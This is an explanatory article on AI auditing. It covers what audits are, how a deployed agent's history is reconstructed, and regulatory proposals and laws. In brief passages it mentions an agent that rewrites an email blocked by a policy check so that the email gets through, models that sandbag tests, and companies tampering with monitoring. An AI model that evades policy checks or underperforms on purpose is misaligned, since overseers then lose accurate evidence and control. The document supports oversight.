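# Audit as a tool of AI governance: regulatory proposals, the reconstruction of agent histories, and benchmarks for drift, upgrades and recovery

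## What an AI audit is

An AI audit is an examination of an AI developer, model or working system against a stated standard. An auditor collects evidence, compares it with the standard and reports a finding that other people can use. Auditing is much older than AI. Accountants audit company accounts, and other auditors examine food producers, aircraft suppliers and computer security. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites an early AI example, in which the news organisation ProPublica tested, from the outside, a single algorithm that the US justice system used to predict reoffending. Auditors of current AI have more to cover, because the companies that train the most capable models keep many of the relevant facts private and many systems now take actions as well as producing text.

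### An agent and its email

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a database or send a message. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, usually over many steps. It does this through surrounding software called the harness, which contains the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, and runs a loop. The harness gives the model a task, and the model outputs a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a request to look up a customer or send text to an address. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to what the model receives at the next step.

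The model by itself retains nothing from one run to the next, so the harness may also store notes, past conversations or facts about a user and feed them back later. This store is the agent's memory. A log is a stored list of events from the run, normally with times. Logs vary widely in detail. One may show only that the agent queried a database, while a better one also includes the query and the data returned.

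*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an ordinary example of what can go wrong. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company has to establish what happened, whether the agent complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Suppose that company policy requires an employee to approve any email containing customer data before it is sent.

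### The five parts of an audit

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the general international guidance on the subject, defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining objective evidence and evaluating how far it meets a set of requirements. If we add what happens afterwards, this definition gives an audit five parts.

The object of an audit is whatever the auditor examines, and its boundaries include a period of time. In the email case, the object could be one run of the agent or a year of its outgoing mail.

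The standard is the set of requirements. ISO allows it to be a published management standard, the law or the organisation's own policies, so the approval rule would qualify. Without a standard, an auditor can describe the email but cannot find that anyone did wrong. AI audits are often weak on this point. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a 2026 scoping review of research on audits of integrated AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification. By contrast, outside auditors under US aviation certification must complete training in a named quality standard. However, more than 66% of the AI audits in the review were concepts or proposals, so the 5% figure is better evidence about a young research literature than about what working auditors do.

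Evidence means records, statements and other information that somebody can verify. If a manager states that they recall a colleague approving the email, the auditor will want to compare that statement with a record, such as an approval event in the log with a time and a name. Auditors have limited time and usually work from samples, which restricts how confident they can be.

The auditor is the fourth part. In the accountants' version of the scheme, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022) lists a three-party relationship, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a report. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, identifies the three parties as the practitioner, the party responsible for the information and the intended users of the report. At least one user must be someone other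 than the responsible party. Engineers who investigate the email only for their own benefit, however well, give nobody else a report to rely on.

The last part of an audit is a finding with a consequence. ISO's definition stops at the finding. That is enough to define auditing in general but too little for a tool of regulation, where somebody has to repair the fault, delay a release or pay a fine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented finding that would fit the email case well. In it, a developer's incident logs keep too little of each conversation for investigators to work out causes, and routine deletion has removed important data before they start. The auditors rate the weakness as medium and recommend keeping flagged sessions longer, and the finding gets an owner and a due date.

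Findings also differ in strength. An auditor with sufficient evidence can give what auditors call reasonable assurance. An auditor who has restricted access, or time only for lighter procedures, gives limited assurance and should say so. For company accounts, MIA reserves the word "audit" for reasonable assurance and calls limited assurance a "review". AI researchers use the word "audit" less strictly. Some distinguish process audits, which examine how people build and run a system, from technology-oriented audits, which examine the system itself. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examining the technology and "assurance" for examining both process and technology, partly because "audit" sounds punitive and backward-looking. Most regulatory proposals use "audit" broadly, to cover both people and technology.

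### Evaluations, red teams, monitors, certificates and inspections

Several activities resemble an audit, and auditors draw on all of them. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Before release, for example, the developer may have tested how well the model finds facts in long documents or how often it refuses improper requests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, uses "evaluation" for any such measurement and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit can include both, but a test score from the spring does not show whether Tuesday's email had the approval that the policy requires.

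Red-teamers attack a system on purpose. For example, they might hide an instruction in a customer record to see whether the agent obeys it and emails the record out. A successful attack proves that this kind of leak is possible, but a failed one shows less, since a more skilful attacker might succeed. Neither result explains the email that the agent actually sent.

Live monitoring operates while the agent runs. A monitor could have detected an account number in the draft and held the message for a human to check. Nian and colleagues accept that such blocking matters a great deal, but point out that somebody still has to explain a blocked action afterwards, and that an allowed action still needs a trace. A company that had stopped the email would still want to know why the agent wrote it.

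Certification usually comes at the end of an audit, when a certifying body attests that an organisation meets a published standard. The company could still hold a valid information-security certificate on the day of the leak, because the certifier examined how the company manages security and may never have seen this agent.

Government inspection is harder to distinguish from an audit, because ISO counts regulators among the possible third-party auditors. An inspection against legal requirements is therefore an audit by ISO's definition. Inspectors differ from private auditors in their powers. Depending on the law, an inspector can demand the agent's records and penalise the company, while a private auditor can see only what a contract or statute allows.

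### Organisation, model and deployed agent

At its broadest, an AI audit examines the developer as an organisation. Auditors ask who may decide to release a model, how the company protects its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and what staff do after an incident. Brundage and colleagues favour this broad scope to help auditors avoid "abstraction errors", in which someone judges the whole by examining one component in isolation. For example, a thief can steal a model that has passed every behavioural test, and employees can misuse a model that has not been released.

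An audit of a model is narrower and examines whether the tests for dangerous capabilities measured what they should have, and whether the filters against harmful output hold up under attack. Gomez and colleagues think it gives the most direct view of the source of the risk, but that its findings go out of date fastest because attack methods and models change so quickly. They expect findings about logging and access controls to last longer, and findings about governance to last longest. These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement, but they are plausible because a company replaces its models more often than its board committees.

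The third object is a deployed agent together with its history. It includes the model, harness, memory, permissions and a record of what the agent did. The same model can behave quite differently in two companies' harnesses, since one might require approval before every email and the other might require none. The history matters because the final action can be misleading by itself. In Nian and colleagues' extended example, the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the content and a human then approved the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the database query and the final email cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or got around it.

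Testing the model alone also leaves some questions about a deployed agent unanswered. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists how humans and AI work together, compliance with law and policy, and the large-scale effects of a system among the targets for audits after deployment. In the email case, an auditor studying how people work with the agent would ask whether the employee who clicked "approve" had read the draft.

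A good result for one of these objects does not carry over to the others. Brundage and colleagues deliberately exclude companies that only deploy models made by others, so their auditors could examine the developer thoroughly, find no problems, and never examine the business whose agent sent the email. Nian and colleagues' approach has the opposite gap, because even a perfect reconstruction of the agent's run would contain very little about how the developer guards its weights.

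### Internal and independent audit

ISO sorts audits by who conducts them. In an internal or first-party audit, an organisation examines itself or pays somebody else to do so. A customer or another interested party conducts a second-party audit. An independent body, such as a certifier or regulator, conducts a third-party audit. "Independent" is ambiguous here, because ISO wants even internal auditors to be independent of the activity they examine wherever practicable. An internal auditor may have had nothing to do with the email agent and still depend on the company for her salary. Most AI proposals need an audit that is independent in a stricter sense, conducted by a party with no stake in the result.

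Internal audit is standard at listed companies, in financial services and in the public sector. Gomez and colleagues describe how it would work at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. A chief audit executive would rank the company's risks, plan audits for about the next 12 months and submit the plan to the board for approval. The auditors would be organisationally separate from the product and safety teams and would report directly to the board, so the managers they examine could not easily suppress a finding.

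Employees who audit their own company know its systems and can work inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may object that the company is judging itself. An outside firm looks more impartial and can start sooner, but the developer must share sensitive material with it, and the firm may also sell the developer other services. Gomez and colleagues lean towards an internal chief who brings in specialists for particular jobs. This can leave the specialists with little to inspect. When METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a set of detailed assumptions and much less on inspecting the underlying evidence directly.

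Timing is also a problem, because auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year and a frontier developer may release several models in that time. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping the annual cycle for governance and slow-moving systems, with more frequent audits where risks change fastest and short reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. They also describe continuous auditing, in which software automatically tests the company's controls all the time. This is close to live monitoring, but it supplies evidence for an audit finding about those controls. The design is borrowed from other industries, and Gomez and colleagues offer no results from a working internal audit function at an AI developer. In December 2025 they saw little evidence that anyone was giving assurance about such a developer's governance as a whole.

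Any auditor has to check whether a procedure works as well as whether it exists. Auditors call this the difference between operating effectiveness and design effectiveness. The credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 breach, but it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. Gomez and colleagues also cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, in which auditors found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures.

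To check the email agent's design, auditors would examine whether the approval rule covers every route by which the agent can send customer data. To check its operation, they would sample sent emails and look for a real approval before each one. The second check needs more intrusive evidence. Organisation charts and policies show what a company intends, and written procedures show how it means to carry that out. To learn what people and machines did, auditors need interviews, incident records and technical material such as logs. METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether outsiders could retrain one of its open models, gpt-oss-120b, to a dangerous level. METR worked from documentation, without direct technical testing. It could judge from this whether the method was adequate, which is a much narrower question than whether the model was safe.

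### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, which a company reaches when an auditor can tell whether the agent followed the rules and, if not, who or what is responsible. Auditability is a property of systems that produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the agent's behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

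An agent can be auditable for years while nobody audits it. It is worse if a skilled auditor has full legal powers but the harness never stored approvals, because she cannot decide whether the email broke the approval rule, however many other events the log contains. Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions, which run from recovering the actions to protecting the record against changes, and they claim that no agent system can be accountable without it. The claim follows almost directly from their definition of accountability. In ordinary law, a court may hold a company liable for an email sent in its name without learning which component failed. The ruling may compensate the customer, but the company cannot learn from it whether to repair the model, the harness, the approval step or the outside service.

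Even a complete record may not show whether a rule was broken. Nian and colleagues limit their formal account to rules that a machine can check, such as a requirement for prior approval. They list rules such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer" as an open problem. The complaint that started the email case concerns a rule of this kind. The record might prove that an employee approved the message, but a person would still have to read the message and judge whether it disclosed too much.

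The definition of an audit raises two practical questions. The first is who should audit whom, and with what authority, since the email involved a model developer, a company that deployed the agent, an outside service and an employee. The second is what evidence the agent must leave, which has to be decided before it runs because no audit can reach a finding about the email from evidence that nobody kept.

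## Proposals to make audit the main tool of AI regulation

Researchers proposed independent audits as a way to govern AI before chatbots became mass-market products. In *Governing AI safety through independent audits* (2021), Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues thought that existing principles for highly automated systems, such as self-driving vehicles, were too costly to follow and too hard to enforce. They proposed an independent audit with three parts: an advance risk assessment, an audit trail of the system in operation, and a check that the system complies with local law. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make AI companies accountable, and that much would depend on the institutions that give outside auditors their role.

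*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed three layers of audit, covering the company that provides a model, the model itself before its release, and the applications that other companies build on it. In the case of the leaked email, an application audit would cover the company that deployed the agent, whereas most later designs cover only the developer.

### Graded audits of frontier developers

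Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed design in January 2026. In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, outsiders with deep, secure access to a developer's non-public information verify its claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" means general-purpose AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, so the set of developers covered changes as models improve. The design is for developers that keep their model weights private, since published weights raise different problems of access.

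The auditors would cover four kinds of risk. People may deliberately misuse a system, for instance to attack computer networks. A system may do something nobody intended, such as deleting important files. Thieves may steal a model or its users' data. Harm may also emerge from how people relate to AI, as when a user becomes emotionally dependent on it. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures. The list covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. It leaves out slow changes to society, such as a general loss of skills as people hand analytical work to AI.

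For each risk, auditors would examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. They would include hardware because records of chip use can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned. Auditors who look at only one product could make the abstraction errors described earlier. They might approve the main product while a riskier model runs inside the company, or test a configuration that engineers later change by adding a tool or loosening a filter. They might also miss dangers that arise only when individually safe components are combined.

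Few audits could examine all of this in depth, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit's results.

An AAL-1 audit gives limited assurance about a single system and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors have black-box access: they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside the model. They can try several versions, read the model's written reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The company gives them formal statements, an organisation chart and a small amount of non-public information about the system. They might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Because they mostly take the company at its word, they would miss an undisclosed model or any deliberate concealment. Brundage and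 colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at this level.

At AAL-2, auditors spend months on an audit and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They have partial access to the internals of key systems and can examine them with every safeguard removed. The company also provides samples of its training and testing logs, records of how it allocated computing power, reports of past incidents, and its safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Auditors interview staff in several departments, repeat some of the company's tests, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. An auditor could confirm that the company followed its own release procedure, and would probably notice if it had published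 only its favourable results. Auditors at this level still assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

AAL-3 is closer to permanent supervision. The lead auditor stays for years, with full access to every model, its training data and the company's internal communications about safety. The auditors may examine any process or decision, and they review large training runs and releases as they happen. They account for the company's computing power closely enough to state that the company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. They should catch most concealment, but a company that had tampered with the monitoring equipment might still escape detection.

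AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Several independent teams inspect buildings without notice and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power or theft. The chips supply cryptographic evidence of what they have run, and inspectors destroy hardware samples to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrow this level from arms control and suggest it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Governments would probably have to take part, because some of the evidence would concern national security.

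Brundage and colleagues estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, though they acknowledge that these figures are rough guesses. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

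Auditors at every level would judge the company against a mixture of its own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no sufficiently detailed and generally accepted set of criteria exists. The auditor's fee must never depend on the result, and at AAL-3 it must come from somebody other than the audited company. At lower levels the company may still pay, although Brundage and colleagues want progress towards other arrangements by the end of 2026. Lead auditors could not hold shares in the company, and auditors would avoid depending on any one client for a large part of their income. Other professions often limit any one client to 10% or 15% of annual fees, which may be too strict for a field with so few clients.

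A failed audit has no automatic legal penalty in this design. The company can correct factual errors and repair faults before publication. Its board, and in some cases a regulator, then receives the full report, and the public gets a summary. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should assume the worst about what they could not see. A certificate would lapse or be downgraded when its assumptions no longer held. Pressure to improve would come from customers, investors and insurers, and from governments that refuse to buy unaudited AI for sensitive work such as health and defence. Brundage and colleagues discuss a general legal requirement to be audited but do not recommend a particular version.

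### Private regulators and legal protection for joining

In the scheme above, private auditors check a company against standards written mostly by others. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a larger role for private bodies. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. A government might, for example, set a maximum rate for some kind of accident, and each licensed regulator would work out its own rules and tests for keeping companies below that rate. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which, so the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw the licence of one that missed its targets. Its officials would need to know whether the accident rate was acceptable,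 but not how to test every new model.

Fathom, a US non-profit organisation, has promoted a related design in which government-approved private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), assess AI developers. Here too the government defines the outcomes, and each IVO develops the criteria and tests it uses to judge companies. The main difference is that joining is voluntary, with legal protection as the incentive. If someone sued a verified company over harm that its system caused, the court would presume that the company had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A company that failed verification would lose this protection but could still sell its product.

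Brundage and colleagues do not take a side on such protection for developers, but would limit its scope carefully. They think the case for it is strongest where a user knowingly misuses a system in a way that best practice could not have prevented. They also propose a separate "safe harbour" for auditors and researchers. Auditors usually have far less money than the developers they examine, and might refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of being sued if a critical report lowered the developer's share price. The safe harbour would protect auditors who tested in good faith and followed accepted practice from such lawsuits and from losing their accounts with the developer.

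### A board that sets standards for auditors

Private auditors need methods, and someone has to judge whether they use them properly. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim, Martin and colleagues argue that publishing more audit standards could make matters worse, because AI changes quickly and inconsistent standards would multiply. They instead propose a permanent board to write auditing methods and keep revising them. Its standards would cover the whole development process as well as the finished product. The board would not audit AI companies itself, but it could support any of the other proposals here that rely on private auditors.

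Brundage and colleagues describe a similar body in more detail. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress established to supervise the auditors of listed companies after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The AI version would be a non-profit organisation, which could pay more than a government department and so compete for technical staff. It would set standards, subject to final government approval, and accredit auditors. To check an audit, it could send a second team to repeat the work with the same access. It could fine an auditor, withdraw its accreditation or refer a serious case to the authorities.

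The board's general aims would stay fixed while the recommended tests changed with the technology. Several governments could appoint and remove its members, so that no single government controlled it. Many of the members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

### Audits with power to block a release

In most of these schemes, a company can fail an audit and still release its model. A stricter design makes the audit a condition of release. The government sets a safety standard, the developer presents evidence that its model meets the standard, and an independent auditor examines the evidence. If the evidence falls short, a regulator can forbid the release. The burden of proof is on the developer, which cannot release the model while serious doubts remain.

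Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal written mainly for the US federal government, describes several ways to create a blocking power. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each of these companies would assess its own risks in four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Within six months of the law's passage, each would also have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator.

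The developer would give this evaluator its most capable models, an unredacted copy of its latest risk report and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The evaluator would publish a review covering whether the report contained enough information, whether its reasoning was rigorous, whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagreed about the level of risk. Evaluators would have to protect trade secrets and national security information, but the developer generally could not restrict anything else they published. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from government money or a common industry fund. The government could also rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, which would make it harder for companies to choose a lenient one.

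Anthropic presents the power to block as a set of options and suggests that lawmakers could start with a lighter version. A government agency could act if a company had not published the required documents or evaluations, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a stake in the result, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found that the company's models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency could then fine the company, stop it from deploying further models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

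One optional limit on this power would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The audit would then matter a great deal, because the agency could block a model as too dangerous only if the evaluator found excessive risk or the developer admitted it. Another option would make the agency go to court for every remedy. However, Anthropic does not tie the evaluations to individual releases, so a company with its paperwork in order could apparently release a new model before any outsider had examined it. This is a weaker barrier than an audit before every release.

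### Government examiners first

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that government examiners do all the work at first, to avoid waiting for a private auditing industry to mature. Private verifiers may join them later. The scheme covers only developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, ten times Anthropic's figure, and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

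Each developer would publish a safety framework, a document that explains how the developer tests for severe risks and what results would make it respond. The frameworks would cover weapons capable of mass casualties, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and automated AI research. Several US states already require such frameworks. ARI would add federal minimum standards for their content. A regulator would review these standards on a fixed cycle and could not lower them if doing so would make the public less safe.

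The examiners would then check whether the developer follows its own framework, which ARI calls compliance assurance, and whether that framework meets the federal standards, which it calls adequacy assurance. A developer that promised very little and kept its promise would pass on compliance but fail on adequacy. Private verifiers could eventually take over much of the compliance work, but ARI would never delegate the judgement of adequacy, because it is a decision about how much safety the public should have.

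One group of federal staff would test models, while another would continuously examine each company's practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. ARI wants both because each can reveal problems that the other would miss. Tests can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold without the company responding, and an examination can show that the company never carried out its own tests. The rules would cover models that a developer uses only internally. An incident report or a whistleblower could prompt an extra examination.

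Private verifiers, which ARI also calls IVOs, would enter one area of risk at a time, after a senior official had certified that enough of them were competent in it. At first, the government and an IVO chosen by the developer would both examine the company. In a mature market, two IVOs would examine it, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. Federal examiners would always do a share of the work, to keep the skills they need to check the IVOs. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the IVOs. No IVO could get more than a set percentage of its revenue from any one developer.

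ARI's IVOs share a name with Fathom's but have a much smaller role. They could not make rules or interpret the federal standards, and only the government could impose a penalty. A good result from an IVO would not protect the developer in court. The IVOs themselves might have limited protection from lawsuits at first, while government examiners were checking the same things, but would lose it once the public depended on their work.

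ARI suggests that if a developer and its examiners disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, further development or deployment should stop until they settle the dispute. For sudden dangers, named senior officials could immediately halt development, internal use or release. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold it. The whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

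### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes three kinds of outside assessment. Large frontier developers would hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with frontier safety requirements. The auditor would examine how the company applies its own safety framework, as well as its internal controls and governance. OpenAI wants common standards for these audits so that several jurisdictions could accept the same audit.

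The most capable models would also undergo a compulsory evaluation before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would assess the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for finishing the evaluation, for example because it had too few staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI proposes introducing this requirement only after CAISI has built enough expertise and capacity.

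In the third kind of assessment, private organisations certified by CAISI would periodically examine the most advanced developers. They would start with matters that pre-release evaluations can miss, such as powerful models used only inside the company and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. They would report to CAISI, which would advise policymakers on whether the country needed further safeguards.

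In its blueprint, OpenAI calls for "enforceable consequences" if a company does not meet its obligations, and rejects any blanket protection from liability. It also wants the proposed federal law to override state laws on the same risks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary on the blueprint, Khan (2026) points out that lawmakers would still have to decide what standard of care a developer must meet, who could sue, and whether complying with the framework would count in the developer's favour. Khan takes the annual audit to follow the usual arrangement, in which the audited company hires and pays the auditor.

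### How the designs compare

The table sets out the main choices in each design. Where a cell describes an option, the proposers offered it without settling on it.

| Design | Who audits | Standard | Access | Who pays | After a failed audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Accredited private auditors | Company's claims and policies, regulations, best practice | From black-box tests (AAL-1) to everything relevant (AAL-3 and AAL-4) | Company at lower levels; another source at AAL-3 | Lower or lapsed certificate; pressure from buyers, investors and insurers |
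| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | Licensed private regulators | Regulator's own rules for reaching government targets | Depends on the regulator's rules | Company | Company breaks the rules of a regulator it must have |
| Fathom's IVOs | Approved private verifiers | Verifier's criteria for reaching government outcomes | Depends on the verifier's criteria | Company | No presumption of reasonable care in court |
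| Manheim and colleagues' standards board | Auditors who follow the board's methods | Board's auditing standards | Whole development process | Depends on the law behind the audit | Depends on the law behind the audit |
| Anthropic | Independent evaluators, perhaps government later | Adequacy of the company's risk assessment | Most capable models, unredacted reports, answers to questions | Government or pooled funds (option) | Fines or a block on deployment (options) |
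| ARI | Government, later with private verifiers | Company's framework and federal minimum standards | Model tests and continuous examination of practices | Government, with developers' fees for private verifiers | Government penalties; a halt while safeguards are in dispute |
| OpenAI | Private auditors each year; CAISI before release | Legal requirements and the company's framework | Controls and governance; model and safeguards before release | Company, for the annual audit | Unspecified penalties; CAISI cannot block release |

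Regulatory markets go furthest in replacing detailed government rules with audit. The government sets the outcomes it wants, and private regulators write the detailed requirements for achieving them. Fathom's proposal works the same way for companies that volunteer, while companies that don't remain under ordinary law.

Under ARI, by contrast, the regulator writes the minimum standards and auditors only check whether companies meet them, although what examiners learn can influence the next version. OpenAI's annual auditors also check existing requirements, but those requirements are less specific. Brundage and colleagues observe that current laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy and seldom specify its contents. An auditor applying such a law therefore largely checks a company against rules it wrote for itself.

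The remaining designs mix auditing with rule-making. Brundage and colleagues intend auditing to complement regulation, but they want auditors to choose their own tests and measures of success, and experts to write criteria where existing standards give too little guidance. In practice, auditors would then make some of the rules. Manheim and colleagues' board would make rules for auditors, which would influence what developers do without binding them directly. Anthropic's evaluators would have no detailed rule for how much risk is too much, so they and the courts would decide what counts as "significant risk".

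## Laws and commitments that call for audits

By October 2026, parts of these designs had become law. Illinois passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to be audited. California made rules about who may audit but did not require developers to have an audit. In Washington, six companies promised to work with outside auditors, and a bill before Congress would make a similar audit compulsory. Companies that break their promise may face only criticism, rather than the penalty they may have to pay for breaking a legal duty.

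### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, and the first to also require a yearly independent audit. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and the Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

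The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to retain an outside auditor every year. These are companies that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets this definition if that is later.

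The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the company to publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Section 10 also requires the company to publish a report with each new frontier model, regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, and be truthful in its statements about these matters.

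The company's framework must describe its approach to ten matters, including how it secures unreleased model weights and how it decides that a capability has become dangerous. But the company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself, so in ARI's terms the Illinois audit covers compliance but not adequacy. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority.

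The statute limits the audit to compliance with Section 10, although the law firm Cooley describes it as covering the whole Act. Another section gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own procedure for handling incidents, but would have no duty to check whether it met the 72-hour deadline. The Act's whistleblower protections are also outside the audit.

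The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience of working with experts in the safety of frontier models. However, the Illinois General Assembly did not create a register or licence for auditors, or limit how much other work they may do for the same client. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, so this audit is less independent than Brundage and colleagues want at their higher levels. Suitable firms may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may have no formal audit experience.

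Auditors have a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company may make them read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The Act does not mention access to the models, so an auditor who wanted to run tests would have to argue that access was reasonably necessary. It also does not list the records a company must keep of what its models do, even though one of the ten matters in the framework is the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight controls.

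The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. It must also describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, list the people who took part and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The company may remove information such as trade secrets, but must describe the kind of information it removed as far as it safely can. The state can ask for the report, but the audit provisions entitle it only to a version with these redactions. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

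A bad report carries no automatic penalty. The attorney general can sue a company that has no audit, does not publish the report or breaks its own framework. A court can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered. The Act gives nobody the power to stop a release, and members of the public cannot sue under it. But Cooley warns developers that a published finding could show regulators what to investigate and could become evidence in a lawsuit.

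### California's rules for auditors

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, already requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. Both laws use the same computing-power and revenue thresholds as Illinois. As Latham & Watkins explain, companies must describe in these frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but neither state requires an audit.

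On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors. The first, SB 813, allows California's Government Operations Agency to designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The enacted text (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) expressly allows companies to develop and deploy AI in California without engaging an IVO or undergoing an audit. To be designated, an auditor must show expertise in assessing AI risks and independence from the companies it assesses. It may charge them market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example after a serious misstatement in an audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

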